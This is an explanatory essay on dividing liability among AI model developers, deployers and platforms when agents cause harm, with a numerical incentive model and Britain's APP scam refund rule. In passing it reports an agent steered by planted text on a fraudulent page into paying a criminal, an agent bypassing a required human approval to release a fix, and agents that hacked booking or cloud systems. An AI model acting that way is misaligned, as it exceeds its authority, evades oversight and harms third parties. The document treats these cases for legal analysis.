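# Splitting liability between model developers and deployers when AI agents cause harm

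## Who stands behind an AI agent, and the ways to divide a loss

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out a task over several steps, with little human involvement after the instruction. Most agents combine a large language model, which selects the next step, with tools that perform it, such as a web browser or a payment service. Companies already use them to write code, answer customers and buy goods. Nobody can sue an agent, because only a person, a company or another body with legal personality can owe a duty or pay damages, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. Courts therefore look to the people and firms behind the agent. There are usually several, such as the company that trained the model, the company that put the agent to work, and the company that ran the service on which the harm took place.

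How these companies should share a loss is unsettled. Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly on point. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that senior figures around the US administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, prefer existing liability law to new AI rules, even though few precedents settle who pays for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. How the loss is divided decides whether the victim gets the money back and affects how much each company spends on preventing the next one.

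In a hypothetical case, a shop runs a purchasing agent on a model rented from an outside developer. A customer gives the shop £10,000 to order kitchen equipment. On an online marketplace, the agent opens what looks like a supplier's page, but the page is fraudulent and contains text planted to steer AI agents. The agent sends the £10,000 to a criminal's account. The criminal owes the whole sum but has vanished. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too far out of reach of the courts to pay. So the loss falls on the developer, the shop or the marketplace, or it stays with the customer.

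### What each party can prevent

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the parties behind an AI agent in the most detail. IMDA convened a group of lawyers, academics, officials and company staff to write it.

The developer trains the model or builds the AI system. It picks the training data, tests the model for dangerous behaviour, builds in safeguards and can warn its customers about the weaknesses it finds. In the £10,000 case it could have trained the model to ignore instructions planted in web pages, measured how often that training fails, and told the shop the result. But it doesn't see the job the model is given, and may not know that anyone is using it to spend a customer's money. Its power to intervene depends on how it distributes the model. A developer that sells access over the internet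 can cut off a reckless client, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The term "developer" often covers two firms, the one that makes the model and the one that builds the agent. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), companies that sell agents mostly take their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones. The agent builder chooses the agent's tools and standing instructions, and can add approval steps that the model's maker never sees.

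The deployer, here the shop, puts the agent to work. It decides what job the agent does, which data and accounts the agent can reach, and when a human must approve an action. A payment limit, a list of approved suppliers or a rule that staff confirm anything above £500 would each probably have stopped the transfer. But the shop has little control over the underlying model, and approval steps can fail. A member of IMDA's group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the release. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway.

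A platform is a service through which the harm passes, such as a marketplace, social network, telecoms company or payment network. (IMDA uses "platform provider" differently, for firms that offer a workbench on which others build agents.) Platforms can take down fraudulent pages, close criminals' accounts and hold back suspicious payments. IMDA's group also asked whether websites should have to guard against agents, for instance with a CAPTCHA, a test that screens out automated visitors. It left the question open, but thought the answer might depend on whether the site knew about or wanted agent traffic.

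The user, who gives the agent its instructions, is an employee in the shop example and a consumer in the case of a personal assistant. Users can word their instructions carefully, watch what the agent does and refuse a bad step. IMDA's group suggested judging consumers by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and doubted that it was fair to expect such a person to watch a general-purpose agent all day. The victim may have no way to prevent the harm; the shop's customer, for example, only chose the shop.

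Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that the developer should usually pay, because it alone controls training and design and can spread the cost through its prices. Herbosch makes an exception for users who know the risk, such as a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool while fully aware of its error rate. The argument is strong for faults hidden in the model but weaker for the purchasing agent, because only the shop controlled the payment limit.

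### Collecting from the payers, and settling among them

Arguments about AI liability often confuse whom the victim can collect from with how the companies that owe the money divide it among themselves. Even if a rule lets the customer sue the developer for £10,000, the developer may be able to recover some or all of that from the deployer.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, barristers and academics backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a non-binding statement on AI harms under English law. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, highlights its example of a hospital that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool injures a patient, the hospital may have to compensate the patient even if it took every reasonable step. It would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution)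 Act 1978. The patient needs to sue only the hospital, and the two organisations can divide the loss between themselves.

Before a loss can be divided, somebody must be liable for it under one of two standards, negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the victim must show that a party owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Under strict liability, a party is liable for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Product liability law is the familiar example, although the victim must still prove that the product was defective.

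For now, negligence is the likelier standard for AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), expects American courts to refuse strict liability for AI makers as long as they see AI as socially useful. In England, the taskforce thinks the product statute generally covers AI inside physical goods but not standalone software. It also thinks a company offering a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that nobody could foresee. The developer in the £10,000 case could not rely on that much, since online shopping is an obvious use of an agent.

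Suppose a court finds three failures. It puts 60% of the fault on the shop, which set no payment limit, and 30% on the developer, which told nobody that its own tests had shown planted text could steer the model. The last 10% goes to the marketplace, which ignored a complaint about the page. The shop then goes bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the customer collects £3,000 from the developer and £1,000 from the marketplace and loses the remaining £6,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer may collect the whole £10,000 from any one of them. The party that paid then has recourse, the right to recover the others' shares. If the customer collects from the developer, the developer recovers £1,000 from the marketplace and nothing from the shop, so it bears £9,000 of the loss (unless the court makes the marketplace bear part of the gap). Joint and several liability leaves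 the fault percentages unchanged but moves the risk of a bankrupt shop off the customer.

The taskforce expects companies in the AI supply chain to divide most losses by contract, but a contract ordinarily binds only those who signed it. The customer in our example can hold the shop to its promise to deliver kitchen equipment, but has no such promise from the developer. A&O Shearman calls the firms between the model maker and the customer the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to recover from the model maker what they owe the customer.

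### Four ways to divide £10,000

A fixed-ratio split sets the shares in advance, regardless of who was at fault. If the law set a 50:50 split between developer and deployer, the developer and the shop would pay £5,000 each, and nobody would have to argue about payment limits or test results.

A fault-based split divides the loss according to each party's failures. On the court's percentages, the shop bears £6,000, the developer £3,000 and the marketplace £1,000. If none of them had failed in a duty, the customer would bear the whole loss.

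An ordered split is a fault-based rule that checks the parties in a set order and makes the first one in breach pay for the whole loss. If the shop is checked first, it owes the full £10,000 because of the missing payment limit, and the developer owes nothing despite its silence. If the shop had taken proper precautions, the developer would be checked next and would owe the full sum. The choice of order therefore strongly affects the result, since on the same facts the developer would pay everything if it were checked first.

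Under a single-payer rule with recourse, the law names one party that must compensate the victim at once and can then recover money from the others. IMDA's group considered this design, in which the payer is chosen for its financial strength or its closeness to the harm. If the developer is the named payer, it pays the victim £10,000 and then claims back £7,000 from the others.

| Rule | Customer collects from | Developer bears | Shop bears | Marketplace bears |
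|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, 50:50 | Developer and shop | £5,000 | £5,000 | £0 |
| Fault-based | Parties in breach | £3,000 | £6,000 | £1,000 |
| Ordered, shop checked first | Shop | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Developer pays first, with recourse | Developer | £3,000 | £6,000 | £1,000 |

The fault-based split and the developer-pays-first rule produce the same final division of the loss, because naming a first payer only determines whom the customer can collect from. A separate rule has to set the size of the recourse claims. Here the court's percentages set it, but a fixed ratio could also do so. The two approaches differ in who waits for money, who pays for the lawsuit and who bears the loss if another party goes bankrupt. IMDA's group was particularly worried about the wait, since settling the recourse claims would mean working through complex technical evidence.

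Members of the same group disagreed about rules that ignore fault. Some objected that strict liability treats a firm that invested in testing like one that didn't, which weakens the reason to invest. Others replied that a firm that knowingly releases an unpredictable agent has accepted the risk, however responsibly it behaved. The objection about testing also applies to splitting losses by a fixed ratio, and the economics in the next section is directly relevant to it.

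### Why agents are harder than ordinary software

When a chatbot produces text, a person decides what to do with it, so that person is an obvious one to hold responsible. Agents act without that decision. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes how, as the user's control disappears, the legal inquiry shifts from the user who prompted and selected the output towards the maker and what the maker could foresee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation. According to Axios, a man in Australia sent an agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and it allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another customer's spot.

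IMDA's group worked through a very similar case in its May 2026 paper. A user asks a personal AI assistant to book a popular class at midnight and tells it to check with her before any high-impact step. The cloud service that holds her details is down, so the agent hacks it. In its recorded reasoning, the agent notes that she is asleep and that the class may fill up. Other people's documents leak, and some of those people become victims of identity theft. The group concluded that this could happen even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care, and that the victims may then recover nothing under negligence law.

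Some members thought the gap was narrower than it looks. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened, so a firm that runs a trading agent can foresee financial loss even if it never imagined the agent stealing from other accounts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK taskforce, which similarly considers it "highly likely" that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That helps the victim, but the "and/or" leaves open how the two companies would divide the liability.

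Agents also keep changing after the sale. The shop adds its own instructions, connects tools and memory, and perhaps trains the model further on its own data, creating combinations that the model's developer never tested. If the agent obeys a fraudulent page, an experiment can sometimes show whether the cause was the model's weakness or the shop's configuration. The taskforce suggests simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards, so an expert could show the same page to the same model without the shop's additions. It also thinks English courts may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. IMDA's group split on whether identifying the cause is an ordinary problem of proof or, as some members felt, an exceptional one.

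Dividing a loss is harder still when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan (2026) describes an agent from company X that hands a subtask to one from company Y, which calls a third from company Z. No human picked that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle how three such companies divide the loss. Most of these systems keep no record of what passed between the agents, so a court would have no evidence for apportioning fault. Srinivasan calls for mandatory logs at every handoff and a verifiable identity for each agent. Srinivasan's options for dividing the loss are joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the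 developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. A fixed ratio such as 50:50 would need far less evidence, since nobody has to prove who failed, but the court would still need to know which two companies should pay.

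## What a split does to spending on safety

Despite the objection from IMDA's group, a firm that pays a fixed share of every loss still gains from testing its agent, because testing leads to fewer losses. Its gain, and so its spending on testing, depends on the size of that share. A small numerical model makes the relationship exact.

### Two firms behind one agent

Suppose one developer and one deployer stand behind an agent. Economists use the word "care" for anything a firm spends or does to make harm less likely. Write x for what the developer spends on care and y for what the deployer spends, in thousands of pounds a year. Expected harm, meaning the average yearly loss over a long run of years, is

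100/(1+x) + 100/(1+y).

If neither firm spends anything on safety, expected harm is £200,000 a year, or twenty frauds like the one that cost the kitchen-equipment customer £10,000. The developer's spending reduces the half of the harm that starts in the model, and the deployer's reduces the half that starts in how the shop set up the agent. Each extra pound prevents less harm than the one before it.

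The total cost is the remaining harm plus what the firms spend. When the developer spends x pounds, an extra pound cuts harm by 100/(1+x)² pounds. That pound saves £4 when x is 4 and exactly £1 when x is 9. Beyond that, each extra pound saves less than it costs. The same is true for the deployer, so the total cost is lowest when each spends £9. Harm is then £10 + £10 = £20, spending is £18 and the total is £38.

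If the law splits every loss 50:50, the developer pays for its own care and half of the harm, so an extra pound spent on care saves it only 50/(1+x)² pounds. It stops spending where (1+x)² = 50, or x ≈ 6.1, and the deployer does the same. Harm rises to about 28.3, spending falls to 12.1, and the total is 40.4. Each firm stops when another pound would save it less than a pound, because half of the saving would go to the other firm.

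If the developer pays for all the harm, it keeps everything saved by reducing harm, so it spends 9 on safety. The deployer pays for none of the harm and spends nothing on safety, so the half of the harm that depends on its spending stays at 100. Total harm is 110, and adding the 9 spent on safety gives 119, about three times the total in the best outcome.

A firm that bears a share s of the liability, written as a fraction, spends 10√s − 1. Because of the square root, even a modest share leads a firm to spend a good deal on safety. A firm with a tenth of the liability spends about 2.2, almost a quarter of the ideal. A 90:10 split gives a total of 52.8, which is much worse than 50:50 and much better than 100:0. The exact ratio matters less in the middle of the range. If the deployer's half of the harm starts at 400 instead of 100, the best fixed split moves only to about 43:57, and choosing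 50:50 instead raises the total from 61.4 to 61.6.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each firm can prevent harm that the other can't. If either firm could instead prevent the same accidents, so that harm is 100/(1+x+y), it wouldn't matter which one spent the money. The best combined spending would be 9, for a total of 19 in spending and harm. Putting all the liability on the developer would produce that result, while under a 50:50 split the two firms would together spend only 6.1, for a total of 20.2. So an argument for making one party pay, such as Herbosch's for the developer, is strongest where that party could have prevented nearly everything the others could. The purchasing agent is closer to the original assumption, since the developer can't set the shop's payment limit through training.

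### Why no set of percentages is enough

No fixed split could reach 38 in the original model. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved the general result for people who work together and divide what they produce. As Rasmusen (1987) puts it, a "budget-balancing" contract, which allocates all of the team's output to its members, cannot get them to choose the efficient levels of effort. The same problem arises when two firms divide a loss instead of output.

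A firm that pays a share of the harm spends on safety until its last pound cuts its own payment by £1. At the best level of spending, the last pound prevents exactly £1 of harm, so a firm will spend that much only if its share is 100%. Both firms would need a 100% share, but the shares can only add up to 100%. In the teaching notes *Moral hazard in teams*, Border points out that this argument covers only smooth rules, under which a small change in the loss never makes a firm's payment jump. The full theorem also covers rules with jumps.

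One way around the theorem is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the loss. If each firm paid the full amount, one to the victim and the other to a public fund, each would spend 9 on care. But each would then face a yearly cost of 29 (9 for care and 20 for harm). Together they would pay 58 for an agent whose true cost is 38, so firms would withdraw some agents that are worth having.

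Negligence avoids the problem differently. Holmström's result applies when payments depend only on the joint outcome, but a court applying negligence also looks at what each firm did.

### What a court has to find out

Suppose a court requires each firm to spend 9 on safety and makes a firm pay for the loss only if it spent less. A developer that complies pays only the 9. If the developer spends less while the deployer complies, the developer owes the whole loss, and its total cost is at least 29, made up of 9 for care and 20 for harm. If both firms spend too little and split the loss, the developer still pays at least 13. Complying is therefore cheaper for the developer in either case. The deployer faces the same choice, so both firms spend 9, and the total cost, including 20 for harm, is 38.

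The percentages in a fault-based split hardly matter here, because neither firm is at fault and there is no liability to divide. An ordered split gives the same result, because once the first firm in the order is careful, the next would owe the full damages if it were careless.

However, the victims now bear the remaining 20, because neither firm owes them anything if both are careful. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in 1980 that people buy a quantity closer to the right one when a product's price includes the harm it does. Under a 50:50 rule, the firms pay for all 28.3 of the harm and can build it into the price. A negligence rule that works perfectly leaves 20 out, so the agent's price is too low and businesses use it more than they should.

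To set the standard at 9, the court also has to know how much harm each extra pound would have prevented. If it sets the developer's standard at 5, the developer spends exactly 5 and the total rises to 40.7, slightly worse than the 50:50 split. A standard that is too high wastes money, and the developer would obey any standard up to 29 because ignoring it would cost 29.

The court then has to find out what each firm did. A missing payment limit shows up in the agent's settings, but a developer's carelessness can be harder to detect, such as a poor choice of training data or a test it never ran. Suppose the deployer is careful and a court identifies a careless developer only one time in ten. A careless developer then expects to pay a tenth of the harm, so an extra pound spent on care saves it 10/(1+x)² pounds, and it stops spending where (1+x)² = 10, at x ≈ 2.2. Its yearly cost is 2.2 for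 care plus a tenth of 41.6 in damages, or about 6.3, which is less than the 9 it would cost to comply. The total cost to everyone is 52.8.

| Rule | Developer spends | Deployer spends | Harm left | Total | What a court must establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 9 | 9 | 20 | 38 | |
| Fixed 50:50 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 28.3 | 40.4 | That the agent caused the loss, and which two firms stood behind it |
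| Developer pays everything | 9 | 0 | 110 | 119 | That the agent caused the loss, and who developed it |
| Negligence, no mistakes | 9 | 9 | 20 | 38 | What each firm did, and what it should have done |
| Negligence, careless developer caught one time in ten | 2.2 | 9 | 41.6 | 52.8 | The same |

Under a fault rule, complying is cheaper for the developer when the detection rate is above about 17%, and the total is then 38. Just below that rate, the developer's spending drops from 9 to about 3 and the total jumps to 46, well above the 50:50 result. In this model, the choice between a fault rule and a fixed ratio therefore depends on whether courts would catch a careless developer at least one time in six. Higher damages can make up for poor detection. If courts would catch the developer only one time in ten, doubling the award is enough to make it comply. The model leaves out legal fees, which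 would count against a fault rule because both firms would have to pay experts to argue about training data.

An early proposal for AI, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), sorts cases into types using a "liability matrix" with four corner cases. The matrix classifies cases by how often the system is deployed and by whether the source of harm is endogenous, as when somebody deliberately manipulates the data, or exogenous, as when the world changes and the training data goes stale. Text planted on a marketplace page would be endogenous. Allocating liability by type is easier for a court than a full inquiry into fault, but it gives a careful firm no credit for doing better than others in the same type of case.

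### When contracts undo the split

All of this assumes that the two firms don't bargain with each other. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if parties can bargain freely, they will reach the efficient outcome wherever the law first puts the cost. When the developer pays for all harm, the deployer spends nothing on safety. If the deployer spent 9, the developer's yearly bill for harm would fall by 90. The developer could offer the deployer 20 to set payment limits and approval steps, which would leave both better off and cut total cost from 119 to 38. The same kind of deal works from a 50:50 split or any other starting point.

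The deal depends on several conditions that may not hold. The developer must be able to check that the deployer kept its promise. Negotiating must cost little, which is doubtful for a company with many thousands of small customers on standard terms. Each firm must be able to pay what it owes. Together, the firms must owe victims the full loss, because people outside the contract take no part in the negotiation. If neither firm were liable, they would have no reason to bargain over safety for strangers, such as the people whose documents leaked when an assistant broke into a cloud service in IMDA's example.

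In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) worked out how this operates through an ordinary market, without individual negotiation. They ask whether the makers of products such as guns, cars and lawnmowers should pay when a buyer injures somebody else. They assume that makers compete and that buyers can see how safe a product is. If buyers can pay for the harm they cause, the best rule puts all the liability on them. Buyers then take proper care and pay extra for safety features that lower their expected damages, and competing makers supply those features. In the numerical model, the deployer would pay the developer 9 for a product that cuts the harm it must pay for by 90, so the developer spends 9 on safety even though it bears no liability.

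### Firms that cannot pay

The result fails when the buyer is judgment-proof. In 1986, Shavell described how people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care and do too much of the harmful activity.

Suppose that every accident costs the same amount and that a small deployer's assets cover only a quarter of it. If the deployer alone is liable, it bears only a quarter of the harm, so it spends 4 on its own care and will pay the developer for only 4 of safety. Harm is 40 and the total is 48. Hay and Spier propose keeping the deployer liable for as much as it can pay and making the manufacturer liable for the rest, a rule they call residual-manufacturer liability. The developer then adds its expected share of the damages to the price. The deployer now bears the whole harm through its own damages and the higher price, so it pays least overall for a product with 9 of safety built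 in. It still spends only 4 on its own care because it can't lose more than its assets. The total is 43, which is lower than 48 but still higher than 38.

In the £10,000 case, this rule would make the shop pay first and the developer pay only if the shop went bankrupt. The effect on the customer resembles that of joint and several liability, but the developer would have to pay whether or not it was found to be at fault.

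Hay and Spier also show how the rule can go badly wrong. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. Of every hundred potential buyers, 99 would never hurt anyone and value the product at $12.99 each. The other values it at $310.01 and will cause $300 of harm. None of them could pay damages. If only buyers are liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys, which is efficient. If the maker must cover the shortfall, it has to charge $13, the $10 cost plus 1% of $300. That is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they stop buying, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyer remains.

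The example depends on the assumption that the maker can't tell its customers apart. That assumption fits a developer that releases its model for download much better than one that sells access and can cut off reckless clients.

Hay and Spier leave open where the chain of responsibility should stop. They ask whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rental truck that Timothy McVeigh used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing should be liable for the 168 deaths. A similar question could arise for the makers of the browser, payment tool and cloud server that an AI agent uses.

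### When platforms should pay

The fraudulent supplier in the £10,000 case is also judgment-proof, and the marketplace did business with it. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) studies a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. If the firms can pay for the harm they do and the law makes them, the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't, making the platform liable for the unpaid remainder gives it a reason to raise its fees, inspect firms and block the harmful ones.

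Which of those tools works depends on how much the firms can pay. A presentation of the model by Hua and Spier (2023) sets out the condition, which some invented numbers can illustrate. A listing is worth £60 to a safe supplier and £160 to a harmful one. Each incident costs the victim £1,000, and incidents happen on 1% of safe listings and 21% of harmful ones. After subtracting expected harm, a safe listing is worth £50 to society and a harmful one costs society £50.

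Suppose suppliers can pay £600 of each £1,000 of harm. A safe supplier then expects to gain £54 from a listing and a harmful one £34, so a £50 fee keeps the safe suppliers and deters the harmful ones without any inspection. The platform may still prefer a lower fee that attracts both, so Hua and Spier would make it liable for the remaining £400, which removes that incentive. Now suppose suppliers can pay only £200. A safe supplier expects to gain £58 and a harmful one £118, so any fee high enough to deter harmful suppliers also deters safe ones, and the platform has to inspect suppliers to exclude only the harmful ones. With these numbers, a fee alone can do this only if suppliers can pay more than £500.

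Hua and Spier find that where only inspection helps, the platform should owe less than the full remainder. Catching one harmful supplier is worth £50 to society. A platform that owed the other £800 of each incident would save £110 by catching it, because it would avoid £168 in expected damages and lose a £58 fee. It would therefore spend too much on inspections. But the calculation counts the harmful supplier's £160 gain as a benefit to society. That is reasonable for a careless manufacturer but much less so for a thief, and Hay and Spier call the proper treatment of a criminal's gains debatable. If the gain is excluded, catching the supplier is worth £210, and full liability for the platform no longer looks excessive. The case for assigning a large share to a marketplace that hosts pages built to rob purchasing agents is therefore stronger than in the basic model.

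The platform's share should be smaller where users choose whether to buy, because buyers who expect danger pay lower prices and the platform already loses money from that. The fixed-ratio problem also arises again here, since any share the platform takes on reduces the seller's and can lead the seller to invest less in safety. In Zennyo (2023), *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, a platform that can choose how to share liability with its sellers takes none for this reason. A law that forces it to take a share may help or hurt consumers, and is more likely to help when the platform has weak market power or faces competition.

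Spier and Van Loo (2024) argue that economics does not justify the broad immunity American platforms have enjoyed, because platforms can make money from bad actors and can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm.

### When nobody can see how safe the model is

In Hay and Spier's analysis, buyers can judge a product's safety before they pay, but a shop that rents a language model mostly can't. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) builds its model around this difference.

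An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option benefits the expert, but with some known probability it harms a third party by more than the expert gains and also damages the expert's reputation. The expert can buy advice from an AI system. With probability p, the advice rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise the system is hallucinating, and its advice is right only half the time. Everyone knows the baseline value of p with current technology. The developer can pay to raise p, but the expert can't observe whether it has done so. The expert can also pay to check the advice, which exposes a hallucination some of the time.

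If the deployer (here the expert) is liable, it makes the right decisions. It checks when checking is worth the cost, skips the check when the system is accurate enough, and avoids the risky option when the evidence is poor. But the developer invests nothing beyond the baseline, because buyers won't pay for extra accuracy they can't see and the developer owes no damages when the system is wrong.

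If the developer is liable whenever the deployer followed the AI's advice, the developer invests in safety. Harm happens when the risky option is dangerous (probability q), the system is hallucinating (probability 1 − p), and its advice, which is then random, is to go ahead (probability 1/2). Expected damages are therefore q(1 − p)/2 times the size of the harm, so the developer can lower them by raising p. The deployer has less reason to check the advice, and might even buy the system partly to shift the blame.

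De Chiara and colleagues show that deployer liability can be the better rule only if it induces checking that is worth its cost, and only while baseline accuracy is in a middle range. Above some level of accuracy, developer liability is always better, because nobody needs to check and only a liable developer keeps improving the system. Their example uses a danger probability of 30%, a harm of 20, a benefit of 4 and a reputational loss of 4. Checks catch 80% of hallucinations and cost 0.2. Solving the paper's formulas with those values shows that a liable deployer checks when the system is sound between about 14% and 89% of the time, and that deployer liability is the better rule up to about 65%. A system that is sound 65% of the time gives the right advice about 83% of the time, because its advice is still right half the time when it is unsound. At a baseline of 50%, the two parties together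 gain 1.12 under deployer liability and 0.99 under developer liability. At 80%, they gain more under developer liability, 2.19 compared with 2.04.

Developer liability can make an expert who cares about reputation too cautious, because the expert expects to skip the checks and so prefers not to use the AI at all. Better checking by the deployer can also make the AI less accurate. If the deployer catches 80% of hallucinations, the developer's expected damages fall by 80%, and so does its incentive to improve the system.

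De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the deployer checked. Under this rule, deployers check too much, sometimes only to escape liability, and they must prove in court that they checked. Once the system is good enough that nobody bothers to check, the developer is no longer liable and stops investing. De Chiara and colleagues also consider shared liability, where a larger share for the deployer improves checking but weakens the developer's incentive to invest, the same trade-off as in the numerical model.

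For agents, the closest equivalent to the check in De Chiara and colleagues' model is an approval step, but approving each action takes a lot of work when an agent takes hundreds of small ones. Kretschmer and colleagues had already argued that AI systems often produce too much output for people to evaluate one by one, and that people can react too slowly to stop a harm. Where that is true, the model's main argument for deployer liability disappears. But the deployer in the model can only check and decide. The shop could have set a payment limit once, with little effort, and a rule that spared it all liability would remove its reason to do so. The model also has a single developer, parties who can always pay, and no contract that adjusts payments after harm occurs.

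### Passing liability on through prices

A developer that becomes liable will probably charge more. Under the 50:50 rule in the numerical model, the developer expects to pay about 14.1 a year in damages and could add that to its yearly fee. The deployer would then bear most of the cost of both halves of the damages. The developer would still have an incentive to prevent harm as long as the firms fix the fee in advance, because any harm it prevents afterwards saves it money.

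Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which the access fee also depends on safety. One provider of a language model (the developer) sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to answer customers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. In the basic version, the firms bear all accident costs.

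The provider still invests in safety, because a safer model saves its customers money and lets it charge them more. But bargaining gives it only part of that saving. Suppose the provider wins half of the gains from each deal and charges a flat subscription, and the value of its general safety data to each firm grows only with the square root of the quantity. Tsoy's formulas then imply that, if the firms are also training for safety themselves, the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. All the firms would gain if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they can't because each negotiates separately. The firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, since some of what each gains comes from its rivals.

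In an appendix, Tsoy moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider. The provider's fees rise by enough to cover its new liability, and neither safety investment nor anyone's profits change. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, by contrast, the choice of who pays changes almost everything. The results differ because the parties can see and agree on different things. Tsoy's firms know how much safety training the provider has done when they negotiate the fee, and in the appendix they and the provider agree on the fee and the firms' safety spending together. This is close to Coase's free bargaining, so the legal split doesn't affect the outcome. De Chiara and colleagues' buyers can't see the developer's investment, so no price can reward it.

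Unlike dividing existing liability, adding new liability changes investment in Tsoy's model. It raises the reward for preventing accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which gives firms less reason to invest. The first effect is larger when safety training can prevent most of those accidents.

Tsoy assumes that downstream firms are alike, that access to the AI model does not let one of them drive out its rivals, and that regulators enforce rules perfectly. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which become predictably less frequent with more safety training. It excludes catastrophic risk, which would bring back the judgment-proof problem for the developer. A developer can add the cost of a thousand mistaken refunds to its fees, but it has little reason to charge for, or to prevent, the part of a loss that exceeds its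 assets.

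## Britain's 50:50 rule for payment scams

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks to share the cost of refunding victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal deceives people into sending money from their own bank accounts, for example to pay for a holiday that doesn't exist. The victim's bank refunds the victim, and the bank that received the money pays half of that refund, even if neither bank did anything wrong. UK consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

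The payers are banks and not AI companies, but the situation resembles the numerical model in the last section. Two firms can each prevent part of the harm, and the thief rarely pays. ("Bank" here also covers building societies, electronic money firms and anyone else who runs payment accounts, more than 1,500 firms in all.)

### From the claim to the refund

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), the policy statement behind the rule, gives the example of a customer who sees a holiday advertised on social media and pays £4,500 by bank transfer. A few days later she realises the company was fake. Under the current rule, she reports the scam to her bank, the sending bank, which has two hours to notify the receiving bank. The sending bank then decides whether her claim qualifies, and has five business days to pay her. It can pause this deadline while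 it waits for information, but it must close the case within 35 business days of her report.

The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so she gets at least £4,400. The sending bank then collects £2,200 from the receiving bank. The receiving bank can submit evidence, for instance that the holiday company was genuine and simply gave poor service, but the sending bank makes the decision. If the sending bank waives the excess, it pays her £4,500 and still recovers only £2,200. If the receiving bank freezes some of the stolen money, the two banks share it equally until they have covered their costs, and she gets anything left over.

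The rule requires refunds only up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator first announced a cap of £415,000 but lowered it before the rule took effect. FF News' *PSR continues to take bold action on APP fraud* describes the higher figure as the most the Financial Ombudsman Service could award. The £85,000 cap covers more than 95% of the money in refundable claims, and more than 99% of those claims fall below it.

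A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or who, through gross negligence, failed to meet the "standard of caution". Under that standard, customers are expected to consider clear warnings, report the scam promptly and within 13 months of the last payment, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and let the bank tell the police. The bank has to prove gross negligence, which the Payment Systems Regulator defines as "a very significant degree of carelessness", so clicking past a warning is not automatically enough. Neither the standard nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

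The rule's exclusions matter as much as the split. The rule covers transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments, the near-instant system that carries most of these scams, and a parallel Bank of England rule covers CHAPS, the system for very large payments. Neither covers international payments, payments for unlawful purposes, disputes with genuine sellers, or transfers between a customer's own accounts unless somebody else controls the receiving one. The last exclusion usually rules out cryptocurrency scams, because the victim typically sends pounds to an account in her own name at an exchange and then sends cryptocurrency to the thief. Only individuals, small charities and microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets) can claim.

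### The voluntary code that came before

From May 2019, banks could sign up to the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, which a group of industry and consumer representatives had written. Signatories promised to detect scams, warn customers and refund victims unless an exception applied, such as when a customer had not taken enough notice of warnings. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant payments.

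In 2023, signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Other banks refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which never signed but ran its own refund guarantee. Refunds varied widely even among signatories. The code generally put the cost on the sending bank, as Frontier Economics explains. The receiving bank usually paid nothing, although it provided the account the thief used.

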